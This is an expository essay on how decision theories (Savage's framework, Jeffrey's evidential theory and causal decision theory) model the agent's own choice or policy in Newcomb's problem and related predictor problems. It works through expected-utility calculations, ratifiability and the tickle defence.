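# How decision theories represent the agent's own policy in Newcomb's problem and other problems with predictors

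## Newcomb's problem, and where a model can put the agent's choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A predictor forecasts what an agent will do and sets the payoffs based on that forecast before she chooses. Two short arguments lead to opposite choices. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

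Anyone who models the story formally also has to decide where to put the agent's choice. It seems to belong outside the world that the model describes, because it is hers to make, but also inside that world, because the predictor has already acted on a forecast of it.

### The problem

The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. Before she arrived, the predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected her to take that box alone. It has been right in 99% of past cases. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change the contents.

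Nozick said only that the predictor is almost certain to be right. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) use the 99% figure.

Neal requires the predictor to be as accurate for people who take one box as for people who take two, because if nearly everybody took both boxes, a predictor with no skill could score 99% by always forecasting "both". He also requires that the agent know nothing about herself that would make the overall accuracy figure a bad guide to her own case. Suppose the predictor asked her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. If she is one, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, which removes the puzzle.

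### The case for one box and the case for two

A modeller can describe the payoffs in two ways, depending on which facts count as the possible states of the world. A state here describes everything relevant that the model does not leave to the agent's choice.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
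| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The argument for taking one box uses the two right-hand columns. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so she will almost certainly get $1 million if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both.

The case for two-boxing rests on comparing her payoffs in the columns for a full and an empty box, since the money is already there or it is not. If it is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is said to "dominate" one-boxing because it leaves her $1,000 better off either way.

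To put numbers on these arguments one needs the idea of expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and in this problem it is simplest to let one dollar count as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, writes the traditional formula for an act A with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ as

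EU(A) = P(O₁) × u(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ) × u(Oₙ).

The outcomes may be more or less likely depending on the act, so he gives a more adequate version that replaces each P(Oᵢ) with the conditional probability P(Oᵢ | A). The conditional probability of X given Y is the probability of X supposing Y is true. It equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y), and this formula leaves it undefined when P(Y) is zero.

With conditional probabilities and a 99% predictor, the sums are:

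- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin, and it would still win with a much less accurate predictor. For a predictor with accuracy R, one-boxing comes out ahead whenever R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, or R > 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were 0.6. Neal, who would also take both boxes if the predictor were moderately accurate, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave.

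The two-boxer uses the same probability p that the opaque box is full, whether the agent takes one box or both. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The one-boxer instead sets the probability of a full box at 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if the agent takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalises the one-boxer's calculation, and causal decision theory (CDT) generalises the two-boxer's.

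Gardner's 1974 magazine column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* gives Nozick's argument for holding p fixed even when the predictor is known to be good. In the example, a man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also inclines them toward scholarship. The son prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing it would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the son's career does not affect who his father was. He concludes that a probabilistic link between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside, and that the act must affect the state. He also cautions that a clear parallel case cannot by itself settle a hard one, since whatever makes the hard case hard may also change the right answer.

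Nozick points out in the same column that the two-boxer expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is best, so she is not hoping to outwit the predictor. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, while most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent. Philosophers lean the other way, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

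### Act, decision and policy

So far "choice" has covered three things that need separate names. An act is what the agent does on one occasion, such as taking one box. A decision is the step in her deliberation where she settles what to do. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or probabilities of acts, to every observation she might make. In the plain version of Newcomb's problem she observes nothing new and does nothing at random, so each of the three determines the other two and the distinction seems unnecessary.

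A coin toss can separate the agent's decision and policy from her act. Suppose she decides at noon to toss a fair coin at one o'clock, and to take one box on heads and both on tails. Once she has decided, her policy is fixed, but her act is still open. Someone who could read her mind perfectly at noon would know her policy but would still be wrong about her act half the time, unless he could also predict the coin.

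Nozick closed this gap in 1969 by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will randomise. Neal finds this stipulation unmotivated, about as odd as a rule against agents who use logarithms while deliberating. Without it, he considers a case where half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and forecasts the more likely act for each is right 80% of the time. But an agent who has settled on 0.8 can infer that her opaque box is full. The forecast is then certain to be right if her randomiser selects one box and certain to be wrong if it selects both. The 80% accuracy therefore applies to her policy before she randomises, not to either act separately.

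Neal also mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor who foresees one-boxing with probability p fills the box with probability p. How much the distinction matters shows in what the same 0.8 policy earns on average under each rule:

- $200 if the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises
- $1,000,200 if the predictor forecasts the likelier act
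- $800,200 if the predictor fills the box with probability 0.8, independently of the toss

The agent's behaviour is identical in all three cases. Only the feature of her policy that the predictor responds to has changed.

### Three related problems

A Newcomb-like problem is any decision problem whose payoffs depend on both the agent's choice and a forecast of that choice. We will need three of these besides Newcomb's original problem.

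**Transparent Newcomb.** Both boxes are now transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that she would take only that box on seeing it full. Her policy specifies what she does if the box is full and what she does if it is empty. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take only the second box on seeing the million does see it, and gets $1,000,000. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million finds the second box empty and gets at most $1,000, so the prediction that determines her payoff is about a situation she never faces.

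The wording of the predictor's rule matters here. Suppose the predictor instead tries to forecast the act the agent will actually perform. Neal points out that an agent who takes both boxes when the second is full, and only one when it is empty, makes every forecast false. Every forecast is true if she follows the opposite policy.

**The twin prisoner's dilemma.** The agent and an exact copy of her sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither can influence the other, but both know that they reason in the same way.

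The calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. On his account, the prediction need not come before the choice, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction. The million only has to depend on some potentially predictive process that the agent cannot affect. The best example is running a replica of the agent. Another person in the same predicament is also a kind of replica, though often a poor one. A poor replica is enough, because its accuracy only has to exceed 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem.

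**Death in Damascus.** Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought this story into decision theory in 1978. Soares and Levinstein (2017) add dollar values in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000. Death chose his destination yesterday by perfectly predicting where the man would go, and he cannot change it.

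| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Neither act dominates the other. If the man becomes confident that he will stay, he has reason to think Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once he is confident that he will flee, staying looks better. The blog post *Dicing with death* describes a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so the man's chance of dying falls from about 1 to 1/2, even if Death knows that he will toss it.

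### Where the choice can go

In each of these stories, the forecast has to correlate with something about the agent, or the predictor would only be guessing. It could be the act she is about to perform, a disposition she already had when the predictor examined her, her membership of a group whose habits the predictor knows, or the program she runs, if she runs one. The stories leave this open, so a modeller has to choose one and decide whether to include it in the model. MacDermott and colleagues note that influence diagrams, a standard way of drawing decision problems, assign no probability to the agent's decision. Their own models do, so they must also decide how that probability should enter the calculation of expected utility.

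The table lists the main places for the choice, with the form that the link to the forecast takes in Newcomb's problem.

| Place of the choice | What the model contains | The link to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | States with probabilities. Acts turn states into outcomes and have no probability themselves. | No probability connects the act with the contents of the box. The modeller can only redescribe the states, for example as "forecast right" and "forecast wrong". |
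| An event | The act has a probability, as rain tomorrow does. | Conditional probability: a full box is 99% likely given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing. |
| An intervention | The act is a variable that the modeller sets from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. | The correlation exists until the modeller sets the act. After that, the act carries no information about the box. |
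| A variable behind the act | A disposition or decision rule that produces the act. | The act and the forecast both depend on this variable. |
| A computation | The output of a mathematical function that the agent's reasoning carries out. | The predictor works out the same function, or a good model of it, so the same output turns up in both places. |
| An argument of the environment | The environment is a function, and the agent's whole policy is one of its inputs. | The contents of the box follow from the policy directly. |
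| Part of the state | The agent's policy is one of the facts that make up a state of the world. | States in which the policy and the forecast disagree are improbable, or the modeller excludes them. |

One model can combine some of these places. A causal graph can include both the act and the decision rule behind it, as MacDermott and colleagues' graph of Newcomb's problem does. The modeller must then say which of the two the agent should vary when she compares her options, and whether she varies it by supposing it has a certain value or by setting it from outside.

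## The act outside the probabilities or inside them: Savage and Jeffrey

Much formal work on choice still starts from one of two models. The statistician Leonard Savage's model, published in 1954, assigns a probability to every relevant fact except what the agent does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model, published in 1965, assigns a probability to the agent's act too. Both have trouble with Newcomb's problem. Savage's model can recommend either one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on how the modeller describes the states. Jeffrey's model recommends one-boxing under every description, but the same calculation also recommends giving up harmless pleasures that happen to be symptoms of a disease.

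### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event as a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

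| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

An act is just a row of the table. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage adds that question to the states. The table then has four columns instead of two, and every cell still holds a definite consequence.

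The agent ranks the acts by preference. If her ranking obeys Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution P over states, together with a utility function u over consequences, such that she prefers act f to act g just when f has the higher value of

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all states s. The weights P(s) are the same for every act.

In Savage's model, P assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of states. An act is a function defined on states, so P has no value for "the cook breaks the egg into the bowl". The blog post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares the two models, notes that "I choose act f" is never a proposition about Savage's states.

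This separation has three advantages. Savage can derive the agent's probabilities from her preferences among acts instead of assuming them, which requires the states to stay fixed while the acts vary. The agent also does not need to predict her own behaviour. She can calculate the expected utility of an act she is certain to reject as easily as that of the act she will perform. Finally, if one row is better than another in every column, it has the higher expected utility whatever P is, so dominance reasoning never fails.

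One drawback of Savage's theory is that the agent must rank every function from states to consequences, including absurd ones. *Subjective Naturalism* gives the example of an "act" that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not.

Savage also treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. If a rotten egg ruins the omelet, the cook must find another breakfast, so the first row should be split into several, such as "break the egg into the bowl, and have toast if it is rotten" and "break the egg into the bowl, and take the family to a restaurant if it is rotten". At the extreme, a person would choose one policy for the rest of their life, which Savage calls "utterly ridiculous" as a task for a human being. He therefore applies the theory to "small worlds", which are problems cut down to a manageable set of states.

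### Newcomb's problem with two sets of states

In Newcomb's problem the modeller has to choose the states, and the two pairs given earlier produce different tables. If the states are "million there", with probability p, and "million absent", taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing dominates. If the states are "predictor right", with probability 0.99, and "predictor wrong", with probability 0.01, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

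Both tables are well-formed problems by Savage's definitions. The modeller determines the verdict by choosing which probability to hold constant across the rows. In the first table, the chance of a full box is the same whatever the agent does, so the chance that the predictor is right must vary, from p if she takes one box to 1 − p if she takes both. In the second, the predictor's accuracy is constant and the chance of a full box varies, from 0.99 if she takes one box to 0.01 if she takes both. Both probabilities can be constant only if p = 1 − p, which makes the predictor no better than a coin toss. In that case, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000 in either table.

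A richer set of states, recording both the contents and the predictor's success, does not settle the matter because it violates Savage's requirement that every act have a consequence in every state. The state "million there and predictor right" can be true only if the agent takes one box, so taking both boxes has no consequence in it. Whether the predictor is right depends on both the forecast and the act, so including it in the states makes them depend partly on the act.

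P, u and the axioms don't determine which table the modeller should use. Savage admits that he cannot formulate criteria for selecting small worlds and thinks the selection may be a matter of judgment and experience, though he was thinking of how much detail to include, not of predictors. *Subjective Naturalism* describes Savage's states as matters outside the agent's control. That would exclude "predictor right", because once the contents are fixed she can make the forecast right or wrong by her choice. But whether a state is outside her control is a causal judgment, which the modeller has to supply. Causal decision theory explicitly requires this judgment.

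In Death in Damascus, too, the recommendation depends on how the states are described. If p is the probability that Death goes to Damascus, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1, so the man should stay if p is below 0.5005. If the states are instead "Death right", with probability 1, and "Death wrong", with probability 0, then staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1, so he should stay whatever p is. The first table also uses a probability that does not vary with the act, so it cannot represent how p will change as the man makes up his mind.

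Replacing acts with policies, as Savage allows, does not help either, because which policy is better still depends on the choice of states. In Transparent Newcomb, compare the policy "take one box if the million is there, otherwise both" with "always take both". If the states are the possible contents of the box, always taking both is $1,000 better when the million is there and equally good when it is not. If the states are whether a 99% accurate predictor succeeds or fails, the first policy has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and the second has an expected value of $11,000.

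### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states and consequences. All of them become propositions, and a proposition is a set of possible worlds, each of which settles what the agent does along with everything else. Jeffrey, in the chapter *Decision*, describes choosing as deciding to make some proposition true. The value of a proposition A, which he calls its desirability, is the expected utility conditional on A:

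des A = E(u | A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × des(A and Sᵢ),

where S₁ to Sₙ are propositions of which exactly one is true. Desirability is not restricted to things the agent can bring about, since she can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one.

Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the available act with the highest desirability. *Subjective Naturalism* stresses that this rule is separate from Jeffrey's framework, and that a causal decision theorist can also use Jeffrey's propositions, with a different formula for the value of an act.

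Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that the sum gives the same value for any choice of S₁ to Sₙ, so changing the columns no longer changes the recommendation. Given one-boxing, "million there" and "predictor right" each have probability 0.99, so either description gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The same calculation favours cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma if the twins match 99% of the time. In Death in Damascus, with a perfect predictor, staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1, so the man stays.

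Acts now have probabilities, but these mostly cancel out when the agent evaluates an act. The desirability of A is v(A) ÷ P(A), where v(A) is the sum of probability times utility over all the worlds in which A is true. If the agent becomes twice as confident that she will take one box, without changing her view of what would happen if she did, the numerator and denominator both double, so the desirability of taking one box stays the same.

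Her act credence, the probability she gives to her performing an act, does affect how much she values facing the problem. The desirability of "I take one box or I take both" is an average of $990,000 and $11,000, weighted by her act credences. It is $500,500 if she thinks the two acts equally likely, and $892,100 if she is 90% sure of taking one box. This averaging is a key axiom of the mathematical version of the theory, which Jeffrey developed with Ethan Bolker.

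### How accurate the predictor has to be

Write x for the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and y for the probability of a full box given two-boxing. Then

- des(one box) = 1,000,000x
- des(both boxes) = 1,000,000y + 1,000

and one-boxing is better when x − y > 0.001. For a predictor with the same accuracy R about both kinds of chooser, x − y is 2R − 1, which gives the familiar threshold of 0.5005.

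Jeffrey calls the predictor's high accuracy a red herring because only the difference between x and y counts. A predictor can produce a difference that favors one-boxing while being wrong about most one-boxers. If it fills the box for 2% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, taking one box has an expected value of $20,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. With a small prize k and a large prize M, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff when R > ½ + k/(2M). For prizes of $1 and $10, the threshold is 0.55.

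### Newcomb's problem as a probabilistic program

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, use those smaller prizes when they write Newcomb's problem as a short program. Their language has commands for drawing random values and an "observe" command, which deletes every combination of values that breaks a stated condition. At the end one rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. For a perfect predictor the program runs as follows:

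1. Draw the forecast, "one" or "both", with equal probability.
2. Draw the choice in the same way.
3. Observe that forecast = choice.
4. Look up the payoff.
5. Observe the choice under evaluation, and return the payoff.

For a predictor that is right 80% of the time, step 3 changes. The program draws a true-or-false value called "correct", which is true with probability 4/5 if the forecast matches the choice and 1/5 if it does not. The program then conditions on this value being true.

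| Forecast | Choice | Payoff | Weight before step 3 | After step 3, perfect predictor | After step 3, 80% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | both | $1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| both | one | $0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/20 |
| one | both | $11 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/20 |
| one | one | $10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

With the perfect predictor, taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. With the 80% predictor, the rescaled averages are 4/5 × $10 = $8 for taking one box and 4/5 × $1 + 1/5 × $11 = $3 for taking both.

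Without step 3, the forecast and the choice would be independent, and the averages would be $5 for one box and $6 for both. The whole dispute is over whether to include that step. Di Lavore and colleagues write that a formalisation without the correlation is generally accepted to be wrong, but committed two-boxers would say it gives the right answer.

Step 3 also doesn't show why the forecast and the choice match. The program draws them independently and then discards mismatches. It would be the same program if the forecast caused the choice, or if some earlier fact caused both.

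### The smoking gene

Jeffrey tried to avoid causal notions, and critics attacked his theory for this. Their best-known case goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 urged people to take seriously the possibility that a gene both inclines its carriers to smoke and gives them lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but Fisher's hypothesis makes a clean test case. Philosophers often replace the gene with a lesion and call the case the "smoking lesion".

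Jeffrey works it out with numbers. A smoker who believes Fisher thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad form of the gene. With the bad form, she has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. With the good form, the figures are 50% and 1%. Once the gene is given, smoking makes no difference to cancer. Then

P(cancer | continue) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.093

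P(cancer | quit) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.025

She enjoys smoking. On Jeffrey's utility scale, continuing is 5 units better than quitting if she stays healthy and 1 unit better if she gets cancer, while cancer itself is a far larger loss. EDT rates continuing 1.8 units worse than quitting because continuing is evidence that she has the bad form of the gene, even though quitting cannot change her genes or her chance of cancer. If she learned which form she had, continuing would be better by 5 − 4 × 0.2 = 4.2 units with the bad form and by 4.96 with the good one.

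A defender of EDT can question how the gene would influence someone who chooses by calculating desirabilities. If all smokers chose this way with the same utilities, they would all act alike, whatever their genes, and the correlation would disappear. The blog post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the original problem ill-posed and tries to repair it with agents who do not know their own utility function. One module of such an agent holds her beliefs about the world, and a separate module combines those beliefs with her utilities to choose. A gene could then change her utilities, and her act would give the first module new information.

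### After the agent looks inside

Conditional probabilities also change with what the agent knows. In Transparent Newcomb, she sees what is in the second box before she chooses, so her probabilities for its contents no longer depend on her act. If she sees the million, her probability that the box is full is 1, and it is still 1 given that she takes both boxes. Taking both is then worth $1,000 more than taking only the second, and the same holds if she sees an empty box. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes both boxes whatever she sees, so a good predictor leaves the second box empty. If that box had been opaque, she would have taken it alone.

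Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a related argument for taking both boxes in the original problem. You already know that if you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes, whatever it held. It seems plausible that you should defer to a better-informed version of yourself, so you should take both.

The follower of EDT has to refuse to defer, which commits her to avoiding free information. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not she looks inside the opaque box. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and expects $990,000, but if she looks, she will take both and expects $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the contents. Updateless theories avoid this problem by evaluating her policy from the standpoint she had before looking.

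### Acts that have probability zero

Jeffrey's formula is also undefined for acts of probability zero, because it conditions on the act. If the agent is certain that she will take both boxes, her expected utility given that she takes one has no value. Jeffrey and Bolker's version leaves out propositions of probability zero. As Skyrms notes, every rejected act reaches probability zero at the moment of decision, so when the agent settles on an act, the alternatives no longer have a desirability she can compare with its own. Savage's theory avoids this difficulty because it doesn't condition on acts.

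Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, accepts the consequence that the agent must remain unsure of her own choice. Hoang, too, divides the agent into an "epistemic system" that forms beliefs and a "decision system" that chooses. The decision system may change slightly before it runs, even if the epistemic system has inspected it closely, so it is reasonable to give every option some positive probability.

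If an agent assigns probabilities to her own acts, a payoff rule can depend on those probabilities. Hoang uses this to prove that no such agent can always expect to choose well. The agent chooses one of n boxes. A predictor who knows her act credences puts the prize in the first box that she thinks she will choose with probability 1/n or less. There must be such a box, because the credences add up to 1. She can work out which box it is, but she thinks she will probably choose another. With two boxes, she must think she is at least 50% likely to choose the wrong one.

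### The tickle defence

Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* surveys how philosophers have answered Newcomb-like objections to Jeffrey's theory. Some reject the objections and take only one box. Others argue that an ideal agent who applied the unrevised theory properly would take both. Still others revise the theory while trying to keep causal notions out of it.

According to the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, the ideal agent would choose correctly. A gene that inclines people to smoke must do so through something, presumably a craving or other desire. The smoker can notice this craving (the "tickle") before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, her act gives her no further evidence about her genes. Her self-knowledge screens off the correlation between smoking and cancer, so P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving). Call this probability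 t. In Jeffrey's example, continuing to smoke is then better than quitting by 5 − 4t, which is positive for every t from 0 to 1, so EDT now also recommends smoking.

The argument works only if the common cause acts entirely through states of mind that she can identify accurately. Whether this holds in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor knows about her that she does not. Jeffrey makes this precise with a model of an urn. The agent and the predictor each draw a ticket, independently, from an urn of tickets marked "one" and "both" in unknown proportions. Her ticket is her act and the predictor's is the forecast. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely, so her draw is evidence about the urn. The chance of a full box is 2/3 if she takes one box and 1/3 if she takes both, so one-boxing is worth about $667,000 and two-boxing about $334,000.

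As she deliberates, she becomes more confident about the urn. Jeffrey represents this with a number t that starts at 0 and increases. If she is leaning towards both boxes, her act credence for taking both is (t + 1)/(t + 2), and the difference x − y is 1/(t + 3). She is indifferent when the difference falls to 0.001, at t = 997, and after that two-boxing has the higher desirability. By symmetry, the correlation fades at the same rate if she is leaning towards one box, so taking both would become slightly better even for someone almost certain to take one.

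The result depends on what kinds of urn are possible. If the urn can only hold all "one" tickets or all "both" tickets, her draw is certain to match the predictor's, and one-boxing still ranks higher up to the moment of decision. Jeffrey finds that premise "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". But a predictor with an accurate copy of the agent would produce much the same pattern, because nothing she could learn by introspection would remove the correlation between her act and the copy's.

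Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses models of deliberation that others had used against the tickle defence. Huttegger argues that an adequate understanding of rational deliberation leads to processes in which the correlation does break, and calls the proposal modest. The argument applies only to agents who deliberate in this way, and EDT does not require anyone to do so.

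### Ratifiability

Jeffrey's own repair, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, relies on the difference between deciding on an act and performing it. An agent who has finally decided to take one box might still take both, through a slip or a change of mind. She can therefore suppose that she has made a certain decision and ask which act would be best given that decision. The decision is ratifiable if the best act is the one she decided on. *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (Dorst 2013) describes ratifiability as a further requirement that more sophisticated versions of EDT often impose.

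Skyrms gives a formal version that conditions on the act itself, where Jeffrey conditions on the decision. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

Σ P(Kᵢ | A) × u(A and Kᵢ) ≥ Σ P(Kᵢ | A) × u(B and Kᵢ),

where the Kᵢ are the states. The probabilities on both sides are conditional on A, even when B is the act under evaluation. For Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, this gives:

| | Having decided on one box (full with probability 0.99) | Having decided on both (full with probability 0.01) |
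|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both | $991,000 | $11,000 |

EDT compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. The test of ratifiability compares the two cells within each column. Taking both is $1,000 better in each column, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. In the smoking case, only the decision to continue smoking is ratifiable.

However, the table's states are the contents of the opaque box. If the states were "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" instead, the probability of "right" would be 0.99 in both columns. In each column, taking one box would be worth $990,000 and taking both would be worth $11,000, so only one-boxing would be ratifiable. Which act is ratifiable therefore depends, again, on the choice of states.

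Skyrms resolves it by requiring states that the agent cannot causally influence. He adds that a modeller who has identified such states can find the best act more simply by maximising Savage's expected utility over them. No one could define ratifiability in Savage's model alone, because it has no probabilities of states conditional on acts. The repair therefore needs both Jeffrey's conditional probabilities and the causal distinctions he had hoped to avoid.

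Some problems have no ratifiable decision. The man in Damascus faces one, since either decision gives him reason to prefer the other act. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that in a version of this case an option can be the rational choice without being ratifiable. Skyrms thinks that an agent who sees that no option is ratifiable may as well choose the act with the highest current expected utility.

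Other problems have several ratifiable acts. Skyrms's "nice demon" gives the agent 1 unit for the first act and 2 for the second if it has predicted her act correctly, and she is certain that it has. Both acts are ratifiable, although the second has the higher desirability.

The gap between decision and act can also restore the correlation. Skyrms mentions Bas van Fraassen's example of a prisoner's dilemma with a clone, which Jeffrey himself reported. If the agent's last-minute slips match her clone's, her act is still evidence about what the clone does after her decision is settled, and defecting no longer looks safe. The test gives the two-boxer's answer only if the forecast tracks her decision and not what she ends up doing.

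Self-knowledge can remove the conflict between the two models. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows she will maximise Savage's expected utility on whatever information she receives, and knows which act each piece of information would lead to, then she is already certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, she is therefore certain from the start that she will take both boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero, so its desirability is undefined and there is no evidential argument for it.

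Jeffrey later acknowledged that ratifiability fails in some cases, and he came to doubt that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. In an ordinary decision, the probabilities of states given acts stay fixed while the agent's credences about her acts move towards 0 or 1. Newcomb's problem seems to fix the probabilities of acts given states as well, and together these determine her credences about her acts. If each act and its matching prediction are 99% likely given each other, the probability that she takes both boxes has to be exactly one half, so it cannot move towards 0 or 1 as she decides. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that her beliefs about her own acts are so closely tied to what causes those acts that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation. On this view, Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples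 to EDT.

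## The act as an intervention and the decision as a cause: causal decision theory

Joyce holds that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and that evidential decision theory (EDT) gets it wrong. If so, the error must be in how EDT has the agent suppose that she performs an act. EDT has her suppose this as if she had just learned it, while causal decision theory has her suppose that she brings it about. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates the difference with a watch. Learning that you own a Rolex and not a Timex is evidence that you are rich, but acquiring a Rolex leaves you poorer. Likewise, taking one box is evidence of a favourable forecast but cannot cause it.

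### What would happen if she took one box

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave causal decision theory its first well-known form. They observe that a person weighing a major decision considers each act and asks what would happen if she performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen".

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had already suggested, in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, how to put such sentences into the formula for expected utility. Jeffrey's formula weights each outcome by P(S | A). Stalnaker's uses P(A > S), the probability that S would obtain if A were performed:

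U(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × u(A and Sᵢ).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper call this quantity "utility" and Jeffrey's quantity "value". Utility measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals, and value measures how welcome the news of the act would be.

In Newcomb's problem the agent cannot change the contents of the opaque box. The counterfactuals "if she took one box, the opaque box would be full" and "if she took both, it would be full" are therefore each true exactly when the box is already full. Both have probability p, the probability that the box is full, so the formula reproduces the two-boxer's calculation.

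Stalnaker (1980) accepts the implication that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet that she will not get the million, and that if she had taken one, she should have bet that she would. But she has no reason to wish she had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not what was in the boxes.

The argument depends on how we read the counterfactuals. English also allows "back-tracking" counterfactuals, which reason from the act to what must have led up to it, such as "if I took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there". Lewis writes in *Why Aincha Rich* that only the ordinary, forward-looking kind persuades two-boxers. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that an agent who has not made up her mind has very good reason to assert that she would get only $1,000 by two-boxing, and none to assert that she would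 get $1,001,000.

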